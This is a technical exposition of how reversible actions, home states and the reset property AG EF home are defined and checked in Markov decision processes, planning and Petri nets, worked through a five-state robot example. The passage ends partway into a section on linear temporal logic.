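# Defining reversible actions by the ability to return: reachability, home states and the reset property in Markov decision processes

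## What it means to be able to return in a Markov decision process

An action is reversible if, after taking it, the agent can still get back to the state it left or to some designated home state. Researchers in automated planning, reinforcement learning and formal verification have worked on versions of this idea. It is appealing partly because it provides a test of safety that does not require a list of everything that could go wrong. Researchers usually make it exact using a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent whose actions have partly random results.

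*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) begins by illustrating why the ability to return matters, using the example of a novice learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter. The novice spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts, puts it straight back down, and repeats this with a little more height and steering, always staying low enough that switching off would land it safely. The novice can therefore learn what the unfamiliar controls do while remaining able to return safely to the ground. Most exploration algorithms in reinforcement learning include no such precaution. Their guarantees assume that every state can be reached from every other under some policy, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". An MDP with this property is called "communicating", though papers on safe exploration often say "ergodic". A robot helicopter that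 has crashed cannot recover on its own, so the assumption fails exactly where a mistake would be serious.

Planning researchers have a related reason to care about reversibility. In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues point out that a reversible action cannot lead into a dead end unless the agent was already in one. An agent that can go back can still reach everything it could reach before the action. This helps most when the agent plans only a few steps ahead and would not foresee the dead end.

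The newest motive comes from software agents that act on a user's behalf. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, describe a shopping agent for which every step costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" costs 1, whether the item went into the cart or sold out before it could be added. Undoing "place order" costs at least 12 once the item has shipped, because the agent must return it, search again and add it again. They suggest that the agent could add items to the cart on its own but ask a human before placing an order.

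### The model and its graph

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states, one of them initial, a finite set of actions, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available there. The probability p(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to s′ depends on s and a but on nothing earlier, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. Most MDPs also have rewards, but these do not affect whether an agent can return.

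A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions. It may use the whole history or only the current state, in which case it is called "memoryless". Once the policy is fixed, what happens depends only on chance.

*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) defines the remaining notions, which are about graphs. A path is a sequence of states and actions in which every step has probability above zero. The reachable set of a state contains every state that some finite path from it leads to. The transition graph has one node per state and an arrow from s to s′ whenever some action leads from s to s′ with probability above zero. A transition with probability 0.001 therefore gets the same arrow as one with probability 1.

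A set of states is strongly connected if a path leads from each of its states to each of the others. A strongly connected component is a strongly connected set to which no states can be added without breaking this property. Two different states lie in the same component exactly when the graph has a round trip between them, so finding the components is a natural first step in studying return. Tarjan's algorithm finds all of them in time proportional to the number of states and arrows. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) requires a non-trivial path, so a lone state counts as a component only if it has an arrow to itself, while under Suilen's definition a lone state always qualifies.

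### A robot with five states

Consider a robot that starts at a dock and works around a hall.

| State | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dock (D) | go | H, with probability 1 |
| Hall (H) | back | D, with probability 1 |
| Hall (H) | ramp | R, with probability 1 |
| Hall (H) | ledge | L, with probability 1 |
| Ramp (R) | climb | H with probability 0.8, R with probability 0.2 |
| Ledge (L) | jump | H with probability 0.9, P with probability 0.1 |
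| Pit (P) | none | the robot stays in P |

The pit has no exit. Modellers usually give such a state a single action that leads back to it with probability 1, as Volk and colleagues do for a board game that has ended.

The robot can reach all five states from the dock. D, H, R and L form one strongly connected component, because each has a path to H and H has a path to each. P is a component by itself. If the dock is the home state, P is a trap, because no sequence of actions and outcomes leads from P back to the dock.

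The robot's only real decision is at H, where it has three actions.

"Back" is reversible on any account. The robot arrives at D, takes "go", and is at H again after two steps.

"Ramp" is reversible, but getting back may take more than one attempt. Each time the robot tries to climb from R, it has a one in five chance of slipping and staying at R. The chance that it is still there after n attempts is 0.2ⁿ, which is below one in a hundred by the third attempt, and the average number of attempts is 1.25. The robot therefore gets back with probability 1, although no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough.

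"Ledge" (L) is the hard case. The robot there is undamaged and can get back to H, but the action that could take it there drops it into the pit one time in ten, and it can't try again from the pit. No policy can reduce this risk, because L has only one action.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, have a measure that puts numbers on this. Leaving out discounting, the reachability of state y from state x is the best probability, over all policies, of ever getting there:

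$$\text{reach}(x, y) = \max_\pi \Pr(N_\pi(x, y) < \infty),$$

where $N_\pi(x, y)$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. The reachability of H is 1 from D, 1 from R, 0.9 from L and 0 from P. The transition graph separates only the last of these from the rest.

Classing only "jump" as irreversible warns the robot one step too late, because at L it can only jump. Med and colleagues have an example with the same structure. Airing a room opens a window and a door. Closing both can undo this, but closing the window may break it, and no action mends a broken window. They class airing the room as weakly reversible (every outcome might be undone) and closing the window as irreversible. By the same standard, "ledge" is weakly reversible and "jump" is irreversible.

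### Four choices behind any definition

In *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021) start from the intuition that an action is reversible if all its effects can be reversed, and add that a formal definition has to settle further questions. For an MDP there are four: which state or states the agent must be able to return to, from which states a return must be possible, what the environment may do in the meantime, and what counts as the same state.

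In planning, an action is usually called reversible if the agent can return to the state just before it. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition in its general framework. Moldovan and Abbeel instead consider whether the agent can return to one fixed home state, the state where it started. The two definitions can disagree when a move is one-way. Chrpa and colleagues consider a truck that drives from A to B on a one-way road. If no other route leads from B to A, the drive is irreversible under the planning definition. But if the truck's depot is at B, it can still get home.

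To return to the state it just left, an agent must also remember which state that was. Med and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. An agent can undo a toss from heads by tossing until heads comes up again, and likewise for tails, but no single memoryless rule does both, because at each face it would have to stop in one case and toss again in the other. A fixed home state avoids this difficulty because the target never changes.

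A deadline can also change which action counts as more reversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) counts an action as reversible if the state just left recurs within K steps, and estimates how often this happens. For the robot with K = 2, counting the action itself as a step, "ledge" scores 0.9 and "ramp" only 0.8, because a single slip on the ramp misses the deadline. With K = 3, the ramp rises to 0.96 and the ledge stays at 0.9. Under the shorter deadline, the action that can prevent the robot's return permanently therefore scores higher than the one that can only delay it.

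A definition of reversibility also has to specify the states from which return must be possible. Chrpa and colleagues distinguish actions that are reversible wherever the agent can take them from actions that are reversible only in states that meet some condition. Suppose their truck can get from B to A through C, but can enter only places that are free. Then the drive from A to B is reversible by that route when C is free, but may not be when another truck is there.

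The requirement can also be limited to states that the system can reach. The robot cannot meet the requirement for all five states, because P has no exit. But if only reachable states count, removing "ledge" from the actions at H lets the robot meet it, since L and P become unreachable and every remaining state has a path to the dock. This version is the reset property, which Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, writes as AG EF init, where "init" is the initial state.

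Whether an action is reversible depends on how the definition treats chance. If a return to H only has to be possible, all three actions at H are reversible. If some policy has to return there with probability 1, "ledge" is not reversible. If the robot has to get back whatever outcomes the environment produces, "ramp" is not reversible either, because the robot could slip every time.

If return is defined by a numerical threshold, whether an action is acceptable can depend on how often the robot has already taken it. Suppose the robot must keep at least a 0.8 chance of getting home, counted from when it first leaves the dock. One trip to the ledge leaves it with a 0.9 chance, two leave it with 0.81, and three with 0.729. So "ledge" is acceptable twice and then unacceptable, although H is the same state each time. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to argue that safety is a property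 of policies and that no list of safe states or safe actions can capture it. That seems right for their criterion, which is a threshold of this kind. Actions can still be sorted by whether return is possible at all, or possible with probability 1, because neither depends on how many trips the robot has already made.

The agent may also not know the transition probabilities. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a case with two equally likely MDPs. Each has a way back, but the agent cannot tell which of two routes leads back, so setting out is unsafe even though a way back certainly exists.

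Finally, a process returns to "the same state" when it reaches a situation that the modeller does not distinguish from the original. Volk and colleagues model a board game in which players pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. They record the fruit left on the trees, the raven's position and the die, but leave out the number of players and the contents of the basket because neither affects who wins. When their software builds the model, it treats two situations as one state if they pass an equality test written by the user.

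If the state includes too much detail, harmless actions look irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues describe a small grid in which an agent must push a box out of its way. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so the full state differs from the original. A penalty for making the earlier state unreachable is therefore at its maximum both for this push and for pushing the box permanently into a corner, and gives the agent no reason to prefer the first. Similarly, if the robot's state included a battery reading that only falls, even "back" would be irreversible, because the robot could never again be at H with the charge it had before.

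Too little detail is worse, because it can make an unsafe system look safe. If a modeller merges L and P into one state, "below the hall", that state inherits the ledge's arrow to H. The merged model's transition graph is strongly connected, so it has no trap, but the real robot can still end up trapped in the pit.

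## Choosing where the way back must lead

A requirement that the agent be able to return must specify where to, and the usual choices differ widely in how much they let the agent change permanently. In the conditions below, s₀ is the initial state, "reachable" means reachable from s₀, and "has a path to" means that return is possible, however unlikely.

| Target | Condition |
|---|---|
| The state just left, for action a in state s | Every state that a can lead to from s has a path to s |
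| The initial state | Every reachable state has a path to s₀ |
| A home state h | Every reachable state has a path to h |
| A home set H | Every reachable state has a path to some state in H |
| Every state from every other | Every state in the model has a path to every other |

If every state has a path to every other, the agent can always return to s₀. If it can always return to s₀, the process has a home state, namely s₀, and a home state is a home set with one member. None of the converses holds, and there are counterexamples with only two or three states.

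- Let s₀ lead only to itself, and let another state u lead to s₀. The agent never leaves s₀, so returning there is trivial, but it can never get to u.
- Let s₀ lead only to h, and h only to itself. Then h is a home state, and the agent loses s₀ with its first move.
- Let s₀ lead to x and to y, each of which leads only to itself. Then {x, y} is a home set, but neither x nor y is a home state, because neither has a path to the other.

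The example with u depends on a state that the agent never visits. Memmi proves in the lecture note *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* that if the agent can always return to s₀, it can get from any reachable state to any other, because it can go through s₀. Without "ledge", for example, the robot can move freely among D, H and R.

The condition that the agent can return to the state it just left applies to one action in one state, so meeting it once doesn't guarantee a way back to the starting state. Suppose s₀ leads only to x, and x and y lead to each other. Moving from x to y is reversible, but the agent can no longer return to s₀. If every action in every reachable state must meet the condition, the agent can return to each earlier state in turn until it reaches s₀. Conversely, an agent that can always return to s₀ can undo any action by going to s₀ and from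 there to the state it left. Requiring every action in every reachable state to be reversible is therefore equivalent to requiring that the agent can always return to s₀.

### Home states and home sets

The theory of home states comes from Petri nets. A Petri net models a system as places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. A state of the net, called a marking, is the number of tokens in each place.

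Memmi (2025), in *Home Spaces and Semiflows for the Analysis of Parameterized Petri Nets*, defines a home space as a set that the net can still get into from every marking it can reach, and a home state as a marking that is a home space by itself. The definition works for any system of states and transitions, so it carries over to the transition graph of an MDP, where a home space is simply a home set. If R(s) is the reachable set of s, including s itself, then H is a home set when

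$$R(s) \cap H \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } s \in R(s_0).$$

One of Memmi's nets shows that a single token can determine whether the initial marking is a home state. In its smallest version, the net has two places, A and B. Transition t₁ takes two tokens from A and puts one in B. Transition t₂ takes one token from each place and puts three in A, reversing the effect of t₁, but it can fire only if A still holds a token. If the net starts with five tokens in A and none in B, it can move back and forth between (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), and all three are home states. If it starts with four, it can go from (4, 0) through (2, 1) to (0, 2), where A is empty and neither transition can fire, so (0, 2) is the only home state.

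A home state can be a dead end. In the robot's original five-state model, every state, including the pit itself, has a path to the pit, so by Memmi's definition the pit is a home state and the dock is not. Requiring only that some home state exists is therefore a poor safety requirement. The designer has to first pick an acceptable state, for reasons unrelated to the graph, and then check that it is a home state.

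One of Memmi's working rules is that any set containing a home set is also a home set. Without "ledge", {D} is a home set, so {D, R} is one too. Adding states never makes the requirement harder to meet, so it is easy to abuse. With "ledge" available, {D} fails but {D, P} passes, because a robot that cannot get back to the dock is already in the pit. A designer who kept adding states until the check passed would end up counting the pit as an acceptable place to return to. The set of all reachable states is always a home set, so requiring return to it rules out nothing.

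Home sets for different starting states can also be combined. Suppose a company runs the robot in two buildings with no way between them. Dock 1 is a home state for a robot that starts in the first building, and dock 2 is one for a robot that starts in the second. If the model lets the robot start in either building, the two docks together are a home set, though neither is enough alone. If H₁ is a home set for the starting states A₁ and H₂ is one for A₂, then H₁ ∪ H₂ is a home set for A₁ ∪ A₂.

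The intersection of two home sets may not be a home set, so a designer who wants two things at once has to check the intersection separately. Suppose the robot, again without "ledge", can charge only at the dock and can send data only from the ramp. {D} and {R} are both home sets, so the robot can always get to a charger and can always get to a connection, but it can never have both at once. Even when two home sets overlap, their intersection may not be a home set. Memmi gives a graph of eight states in which two home sets have exactly one state in common, and that state is not a home state.

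The most useful rule is that a home set must contain at least one state from each terminal strongly connected component that the system can reach. No arrow leaves a terminal component, so a system inside one can never reach a state outside it. Suppose the robot carries a parcel and leaves it for good in one of two rooms. Afterwards the robot can still drive around, but the parcel stays where it is, so the graph has one terminal component for each room. There is therefore no single home state, and the smallest home sets have two members, for example "docked, parcel in room 1" and "docked, parcel in room 2".

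In a finite graph, the converse also holds. From any state, the system can reach a terminal component, which is one with no exit, and inside that component it can reach every state. One state from each reachable terminal component is therefore enough for a home set. If there is only one such component, its members are exactly the home states.

Memmi adds that these properties also hold for infinite graphs, but that is not quite right. Imagine a system that can either stop for good or start a counter that only goes up. The stopped state is the only terminal component, yet once the counter has started, the system can never reach it. Membership in every terminal component is still necessary, but it is no longer sufficient. (For Petri nets, even those with infinitely many markings, an algorithm can decide whether a given marking is a home state.)

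Designers often want the initial state to be a home state because it is the idle state, from which the system can do everything it was designed to do. Memmi notes that a reset function usually guarantees this. In the model, the reset is a transition that can fire in every reachable marking and leads directly to the initial marking. Modellers mostly leave it out because it adds an arrow from every node of the reachability graph.

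An arrow from P to D belongs in the model only if staff would actually lift the robot out of the pit and carry it to the dock. With that arrow, all five states are strongly connected, so the robot can still return after taking "ledge".

### One step back or any way back

"Reversible" has two established meanings for Petri nets. According to *Reversing Unbounded Petri Nets* (Mikulski and Lanese, 2019), researchers in the 1970s used a local notion, in which every transition has a reverse transition that can fire immediately afterwards and restore the previous marking. Later a global notion attracted more interest, in which the net can return to its initial marking from every reachable marking by some route. Memmi calls a system with the global property reversible, while Mikulski and Lanese call it cyclic and keep "reversible" for a form of the local property.

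Local reversibility implies global reversibility, because the agent can undo its steps one by one. A one-way ring of three states, x → y → z → x, shows that the converse fails. The agent can get from any state to any other, but no single step undoes another. After moving from x to y, it can return to x only through z.

In Memmi's token net, local reversibility fails in a subtler way. Transition t₂ has exactly the opposite effect to t₁, so it is what Mikulski and Lanese call an "effect-reverse". But t₂ needs a token in A, and t₁ may have just used up the last one. An inverse action helps only if the agent can take it in the states where the original action ends.

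Adding the missing inverse can let a net reach markings that it could not reach before. Mikulski and Lanese study when a designer can add reverse transitions without this happening. In one of their nets, transition b moves a token from the first place to the second and can lead to (1, 1), so any reverse of b must be able to fire at (1, 1). Extra tokens never stop a transition from firing, so the same reverse can also fire at (2, 1), a marking that b never produces. This leads to (3, 0), which the original net cannot reach.

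This problem doesn't arise in nets that are already cyclic. Mikulski and Lanese prove that for every transition in a cyclic net, some set of reverse transitions undoes it wherever it has just fired and adds no new markings. A designer can therefore safely add one-step undoing to any globally reversible net, although global reversibility doesn't provide it by itself.

The notion of reversibility an agent needs depends on what it can work out. For local reversibility, it only has to know its last action and that action's inverse, whereas global reversibility requires it to find a route back, which may be long.

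### Reversible actions in classical planning

In classical planning, actions are deterministic and definitions of reversibility concern return to the state just left. In *On Reversing Actions*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber extended the problem to whole sequences, asking which further actions return an agent to the state it was in before it executed a given sequence. They note that a planner ordinarily knows its goal, whereas here the agent generally does not know the state it must return to. Solving this problem distinguishes sequences the agent can undo from "committed choices". In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) mainly intend this for recovery, where an agent notices partway through a plan that it is in an unintended state and backtracks.

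Later work fixes a set of states S and considers every state in S where the agent can take the action. In the notation of Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a[s] is the state that action a produces from s, and π[s] is the state that a sequence of actions π produces from s. With S_a for the states in S where a is applicable, action a is S-reversible if

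$$\forall s \in S_a \;\; \exists \pi : \;\; \pi[a[s]] = s,$$

and uniformly S-reversible if

$$\exists \pi \;\; \forall s \in S_a : \;\; \pi[a[s]] = s.$$

The two formulas differ only in the order of the quantifiers. In the uniform case, one sequence of actions, called the reverse plan, works from every state in S_a. Otherwise the agent may need a different sequence for each state. If S contains every state, the action is called universally reversible, or universally uniformly reversible if one reverse plan works everywhere.

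A lamp illustrates the difference between universal and uniform reversibility. Suppose the agent can press "off" whether the lamp is on or off. It can undo the action by pressing "on" if the lamp was on, or by doing nothing if it was already off. The action is therefore universally reversible, but no single reverse plan works for both cases, because both end in the same state and a fixed plan can lead from there to only one state. More generally, an action that leads from two different states in S to the same state cannot be uniformly S-reversible, because the agent would have to remember which state it started in to choose the right reverse plan.

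Chrpa and colleagues call an action universally irreversible if there is no state in which the agent can undo it, which is a stronger condition than not being universally reversible. Many actions fall in between. In their example, a truck drives from A to B and can return only through C, which another truck may block permanently. An agent that treats "not universally reversible" as "never reversible" will avoid actions that it could safely take in its current state.

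Morak and colleagues showed in 2020 that deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as planning if the way back may have any length. Chrpa and colleagues found a shortcut for the most restrictive case, universal uniform reversibility. Suppose every variable has at least two possible values and the action changes only variables that its precondition mentions. The action is then universally uniformly reversible exactly when it has a reverse plan that involves only the variables in its precondition. If the plan involved some other variable, that variable would have a fixed value at the end, and the plan would fail for any starting state in which the value was different. A planner can therefore search for the reverse plan in a much smaller model that leaves out the other variables.

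Universal reversibility covers every state the modeller can write down, including ones that never occur, a drawback that the definitions for Petri nets avoid. For example, Chrpa and colleagues count loading a package onto a truck as universally uniformly reversible, in a formalism where a single variable can record where the package is. Morak and colleagues (2026) instead describe states by separate true-or-false facts, so their definition of "universally" includes a state where the package is both on the ground and in the truck. Loading the package in that state and then unloading it leaves it only on the ground, so the action fails the test because of a state that makes no physical sense. Choosing S to be the set of reachable states avoids this problem. Requiring every action to be S-reversible is then the same as requiring that the agent can always return to s₀.

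### Fitting the target to the task

The state just left is the natural target for an agent that may have to undo its latest step, either because it sees only a few steps ahead or because an action had an unintended result. But this target can rule out permanent changes that the task requires. A robot that leaves a parcel in a room for good can never return to the state in which it was carrying the parcel. If every step must be reversible, the robot may never deliver anything, even if it returns safely to the dock after each delivery.

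Requiring return to the initial state rules out the same deliveries, since the two rules are equally strict. This is reasonable for a machine that should end every job in the state it started in, such as a server that goes back to waiting for requests, but not for an agent meant to make a lasting change. The mistake is usually easy to notice because the check rejects the actions the agent is meant to perform.

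A home state other than s₀ suits a system that starts with one-way steps, such as unpacking and installation, and then settles into a cycle. The robot doesn't need to be able to return to its box. If the work can end in several permanently different ways, as with the two rooms, the designer needs a home set. The designer can then require that the robot gets back to the dock and leave open where the parcel ends up. In supervisory control, a branch of control theory, the "marked states" that count as a completed task play much the same role.

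A badly chosen home set is harder to notice than a target that is too strict, because the check still passes. The set may include a state like the pit, or one that is acceptable at the end of one job but useless for the next, such as "docked, charger broken". The condition guarantees only that the agent can reach some member of the set, so after reaching one, it may never be able to reach the others. If the agent has to keep working, the designer should also check which tasks it can still do from each member.

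Requiring a path from every state to every other preserves every option in the model, which makes it attractive when nobody knows yet which states will matter. But a single permanent change anywhere violates this requirement, even in a part of the model that the agent never enters, such as the pit once "ledge" is gone. Although this is the strictest target, it concerns only which states the agent can reach, so it allows harm on the way as long as a path back remains.

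## Writing and checking the reset property AG EF

The conditions for returning to an initial state, a home state or a home set all require every reachable state to have a path to some target. Computation tree logic (CTL) expresses this in one short formula, which software can check on any finite model. Clarke and Emerson introduced the logic in the early 1980s. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) explains the logic and the algorithms for checking its formulas.

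### Labels, paths and operators

CTL formulas describe a graph whose states carry labels, each true in some states and false in others. The robot example needs only one label, "home", which is true only at the dock. For a home set, the designer labels every state in the set "home". The formulas don't use probabilities or action names, so the robot's MDP can be reduced to its transition graph, which has five states and nine arrows.

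Three operators describe what happens along a single path. X means "at the next state", F means "at some state, now or in the future", and G ("globally") means "at every state, now and in the future". Clouston (2025) notes in *Computation Tree Logic* that even "next" is ambiguous when a state has several outgoing arrows, because it could mean all the next states or just one. CTL therefore requires a path quantifier directly before each operator, either A for "on all paths" or E for "there exists a path". So AG EF home is a legal formula, but AG F home is not, because its F has no quantifier directly before it.

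| Formula | True at state s when |
|---|---|
| EX φ | some arrow from s leads to a state where φ is true |
| AX φ | every arrow from s leads to a state where φ is true |
| EF φ | some path from s contains a state where φ is true |
| AF φ | every path from s contains a state where φ is true |
| EG φ | φ is true at every state of some path from s |
| AG φ | φ is true at every state of every path from s |

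AG EF home means "on all paths (A), at every state (G), there exists a path (E) on which at some point (F) the robot is home". The path home starts from each state, so it can branch off from the path the robot is already on. Baier and Katoen also suggest using the formula for error recovery. If the label marks states where an error has been repaired, the formula means that recovery is always possible.

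CTL is defined only over infinite paths, so every state needs at least one outgoing arrow. *Control in Boolean networks with model checking* (2021), which applies CTL to networks of on-off variables, therefore adds an arrow from each steady state to itself. The robot's pit needs such an arrow too. Without it, any path that reaches the pit, such as D, H, L, P, would end there and not count. By the definitions in the table, AG EF home would then be true at the dock, even though the robot could fall into the pit and never return.

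### Similar formulas with different meanings

Other combinations of the same letters look similar to AG EF home. The table below lists the states in the robot's model where each formula is true, first with all actions available and then with "ledge" disabled at H.

| Formula | All actions | "Ledge" disabled |
|---|---|---|
| EF home | D, H, R, L | D, H, R, L |
| AF home | D | D |
| AG AF home | none | none |
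| EF AG home | none | none |
| AG EF home | none | D, H, R |

Only AG EF home separates the robot that can end up trapped from the one that cannot.

EF home is too weak because it requires a way back only from the current state. EF home is true at H whether or not the robot can go from there to the ledge.

AF home requires the robot to get home whatever happens. It is true at D only because the robot is already home. It fails at H, even without "ledge", because the robot could go to the ramp and slip on every attempt to climb.

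AG AF home requires the robot to visit the dock again and again on every path. It would hold if the robot's only actions were "go" and "back", but the ramp is enough to break it. Baier and Katoen reject it as a way of writing "it is always possible to return" because it demands that the return actually happen. Tripakis illustrates the difference with a system that has a normal state and a fault state. Recovery from the fault is always possible, yet one of the system's runs stays in the fault state forever. (Linear temporal logic, which describes one run at a time, can express AG AF home but not AG EF home.)

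EF AG home reverses the order of the two operators. AG home is true at a state if the robot is home there and can never leave home, which is not true of the dock. Suppose the robot could also switch itself off permanently at the dock, and the designer labelled the resulting state "home". EF AG home would then be true at D even with "ledge" available, because the formula requires only one path to the switched-off state and does not rule out traps on other paths.

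### Reversing a single action

CTL can also express the condition that the agent can return to the state it just left. Let at_s be a label that is true only in state s. Action a is reversible in s if every state that it can lead to satisfies EF at_s:

$$p(s, a, s') > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; s' \models \text{EF}\,\text{at}_s,$$

where ⊨ means "satisfies". In the robot's model, every action except "jump" passes, so this test gives the late warning described earlier.

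CTL has no expression for "the state just left", so a designer who wants every action to be reversible needs a separate formula for each state s:

$$\text{AG}\,(\text{at}_s \rightarrow \text{AX EF}\,\text{at}_s).$$

The requirement is equivalent to always being able to return to s₀, so the designer can check AG EF init instead of the long list of formulas. A single formula could also cover all the states in an extension of CTL with quantifiers over labels, which Hossain and Laroussinie (2020) study in *QCTL model-checking with QBF solvers*. But checking formulas of this extension is PSPACE-complete, so it has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

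### The check as two passes over the graph

To check AG EF home, an algorithm first finds the states that satisfy EF home and then the states that can never leave that set. Let Home be the set of states with the label, Pre(Y) the set of states with at least one arrow into Y, and Post(s) the set of states that s has an arrow to. The states that satisfy EF home form the smallest set Y for which

$$Y = \text{Home} \cup \text{Pre}(Y),$$

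and the states that satisfy AG EF home form the largest set Z for which

$$Z = \{\, s \in Y : \text{Post}(s) \subseteq Z \,\}.$$

Y and Z are fixed points, meaning that putting either set into the right-hand side of its equation gives the same set back. In the usual notation, with μ for the smallest fixed point and ν for the largest, the whole formula is

$$\nu Z.\,\big(\mu Y.\,(\text{home} \lor \text{EX}\,Y)\big) \land \text{AX}\,Z.$$

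One fixed point is nested inside the other, but Z does not appear in the equation for Y, so the algorithm has to compute Y only once.

Y must be the smallest solution of its equation, and Z the largest. The set of all five states also solves the equation for Y, because the pit P has an arrow to itself. Choosing that solution would mean accepting that the robot can get home from P because it can get to P. The empty set always solves the equation for Z, so choosing the smallest solution there would reject every model.

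The first pass searches backwards from the dock. It starts with {D} and adds H, which has an arrow to D. R and L both have arrows to H, so the next set is {D, H, R, L}. No other state has an arrow into this set, so the search stops, leaving P as the only trap. After i rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the robot can reach the dock in at most i steps.

The second pass starts from {D, H, R, L} and repeatedly removes states that have an arrow out of the set. L goes first because it has an arrow to P, which leaves {D, H, R}. H has an arrow to L, so H goes next. D and R both have arrows to H, so they go last, leaving the set empty. The pass has removed every state, including the dock, from which the robot can reach a trap.

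If the designer disables "ledge" at H, the first pass gives the same result as before. The second pass again removes L, but H now has arrows only to D and R, so the pass stops at {D, H, R}. This set contains the initial state, so the model satisfies the reset property. L and P still fail the formula, but the robot can no longer reach them.

For a graph with N states and K arrows, Baier and Katoen give a running time of O((N + K) · |φ|), where |φ| is the length of the formula. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* also gives an algorithm that runs in time linear in both the formula and the graph. The length of AG EF home is fixed, so checking it takes time proportional to N + K. If the algorithm keeps a list of each state's predecessors, it follows each arrow backwards at most once per pass. Searching forwards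 from every reachable state separately could take about N times as long.

The graph may be too large to build state by state. A model with 30 independent yes-or-no variables can have more than a billion states, and each further variable doubles the number. Baier and Katoen describe symbolic methods that avoid listing the states by representing a set of them as a Boolean function of the variables, often stored compactly as a binary decision diagram. Each round of the search is then computed for the whole set at once.

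### Foolish actions and fixed policies

The original robot fails the check even though it could stay out of the pit by never choosing "ledge". The quantifier A covers every arrow in the graph, whether it comes from a choice or from chance. Failure on an unrestricted MDP therefore means only that some combination of choices and accidents leads to a trap. Most useful machines can also make bad choices, so a realistic model will often fail.

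The formula is more informative if the designer applies it to a model with some actions removed or to the MDP under one fixed policy. The two checks can give different results, because E covers the robot's choices too. The model without "ledge" passes. But if the designer fixes a policy that always takes "ramp" at H, the robot leaves the dock and then moves between H and R forever. The check fails, even though the robot never takes "ledge". If the policy instead chooses between "back" and "ramp" at H by a coin toss, the check passes.

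If the model gives the robot a choice of actions, passing the check means that the robot keeps the option of returning home, though it may never use it. Under a fixed policy the robot has no choices, so passing means that it has a nonzero probability of returning home from every state it can reach.

Removing actions can also make a model fail the reset property. Without "back", the robot cannot return to the dock from H or R, so deleting every action that looks risky may remove its route back. Supervisory control theory provides algorithms for choosing which actions to disable.

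The formula also counts a lucky outcome, such as a successful jump from L, as a way to return. Checking that return has probability 1 requires a different method.

### Evidence for a failure or a pass

A failed check is more useful if the designer can see what went wrong. *Non-probabilistic Properties*, a page in the manual for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, describes the evidence that the tool provides for simple formulas, where φ is a plain condition on states. If AG φ is false, PRISM gives a path to a state where φ is false. If EF φ is true, it gives a path to a state where φ is true.

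The path D, H, L, P shows how the robot can get into the pit. It also shows where the designer could intervene, because H is the only state on the path where the robot has a choice. The path cannot show that the pit is a trap, because that is a claim that no path from P contains the dock. Baier and Katoen note that it is unclear what a counterexample to a formula beginning with E should be, since the formula is false only when no path satisfies it.

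A complete counterexample to AG EF home therefore consists of a path to a trap and a set of states that contains the trap, does not contain home and has no arrow leading out. Anyone can verify the set by going through its arrows, without trusting the software. For the pit, the set is {P}, whose only arrow leads back to P. If the robot could fall into a large basement and drive around there, the set would include every position in the basement that the robot could reach.

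Clarke, Jha and colleagues wrote in *Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking* (2002) that the best model checkers of the time could produce only relatively simple counterexamples. In a master's thesis, Shoham developed "annotated counterexamples", which cover every CTL formula and contain only what is needed to explain the failure.

If the check passes, the first pass has already found the evidence, which is a route home from every reachable state. We can number each state by the round in which it joined the set, so that D gets 0, H gets 1 and R gets 2. Every state except the dock has an arrow to a state whose number is lower by one, and following these arrows leads home. Each number is the length of a shortest path to the dock, so it never exceeds N − 1, because a shortest path doesn't visit any state twice. Hossain and Laroussinie use similar distances in one of their methods.

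### Trivial passes and slow returns

A model can also satisfy AG EF home trivially. F includes the present, so a robot that is already home satisfies EF home without moving. If the designer removes "go" and leaves the robot at the dock forever, AG EF home is true.

A designer can rule out the motionless robot by also requiring that the robot can do its job, for example with the formula EF at_R if the job is on the ramp. When home is the initial state, it is enough to check EF at_R once, in that state, because the robot can always return to the dock and reach the ramp from there.

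AG EF home also sets no limit on how long the return takes. A robot that is 10,000 steps from the dock passes just as easily as one that is next to it. To require a route of at most k steps, the designer can stop the first pass after k rounds and start the second pass from the set found so far. In CTL, the requirement for k = 2 is

$$\text{AG}\,\big(\text{home} \lor \text{EX}\,(\text{home} \lor \text{EX home})\big).$$

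Without "ledge", the robot meets this requirement but would fail the one for k = 1, because the ramp is two steps from the dock. The bound k limits only the length of the shortest route when every step succeeds, so slips on the ramp can make the actual return longer.

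## Why linear temporal logic cannot state the reset property

Many designers cannot write the reset property, AG EF home, in the notation they use. No formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) can express it, and the formal-methods consultant Hillel Wayne, in *Proving What's Possible* (2026), calls LTL the mainstream notation for properties of systems. Wayne's two main tools, Alloy and TLA+, have no built-in way to state that something is possible.

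### Formulas about a single run

LTL keeps the operators X, F and G but drops the path quantifiers A and E. It also has an operator U, for "until". Each formula is true or false of one infinite run π = s₀ s₁ s₂ …. If πᵢ is the part of the run from sᵢ onwards, the definitions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi \models p &\iff s_0 \text{ has the label } p\\
\pi \models \text{X}\,\varphi &\iff \pi_1 \models \varphi\\
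\pi \models \text{F}\,\varphi &\iff \pi_i \models \varphi \text{ for some } i \ge 0\\
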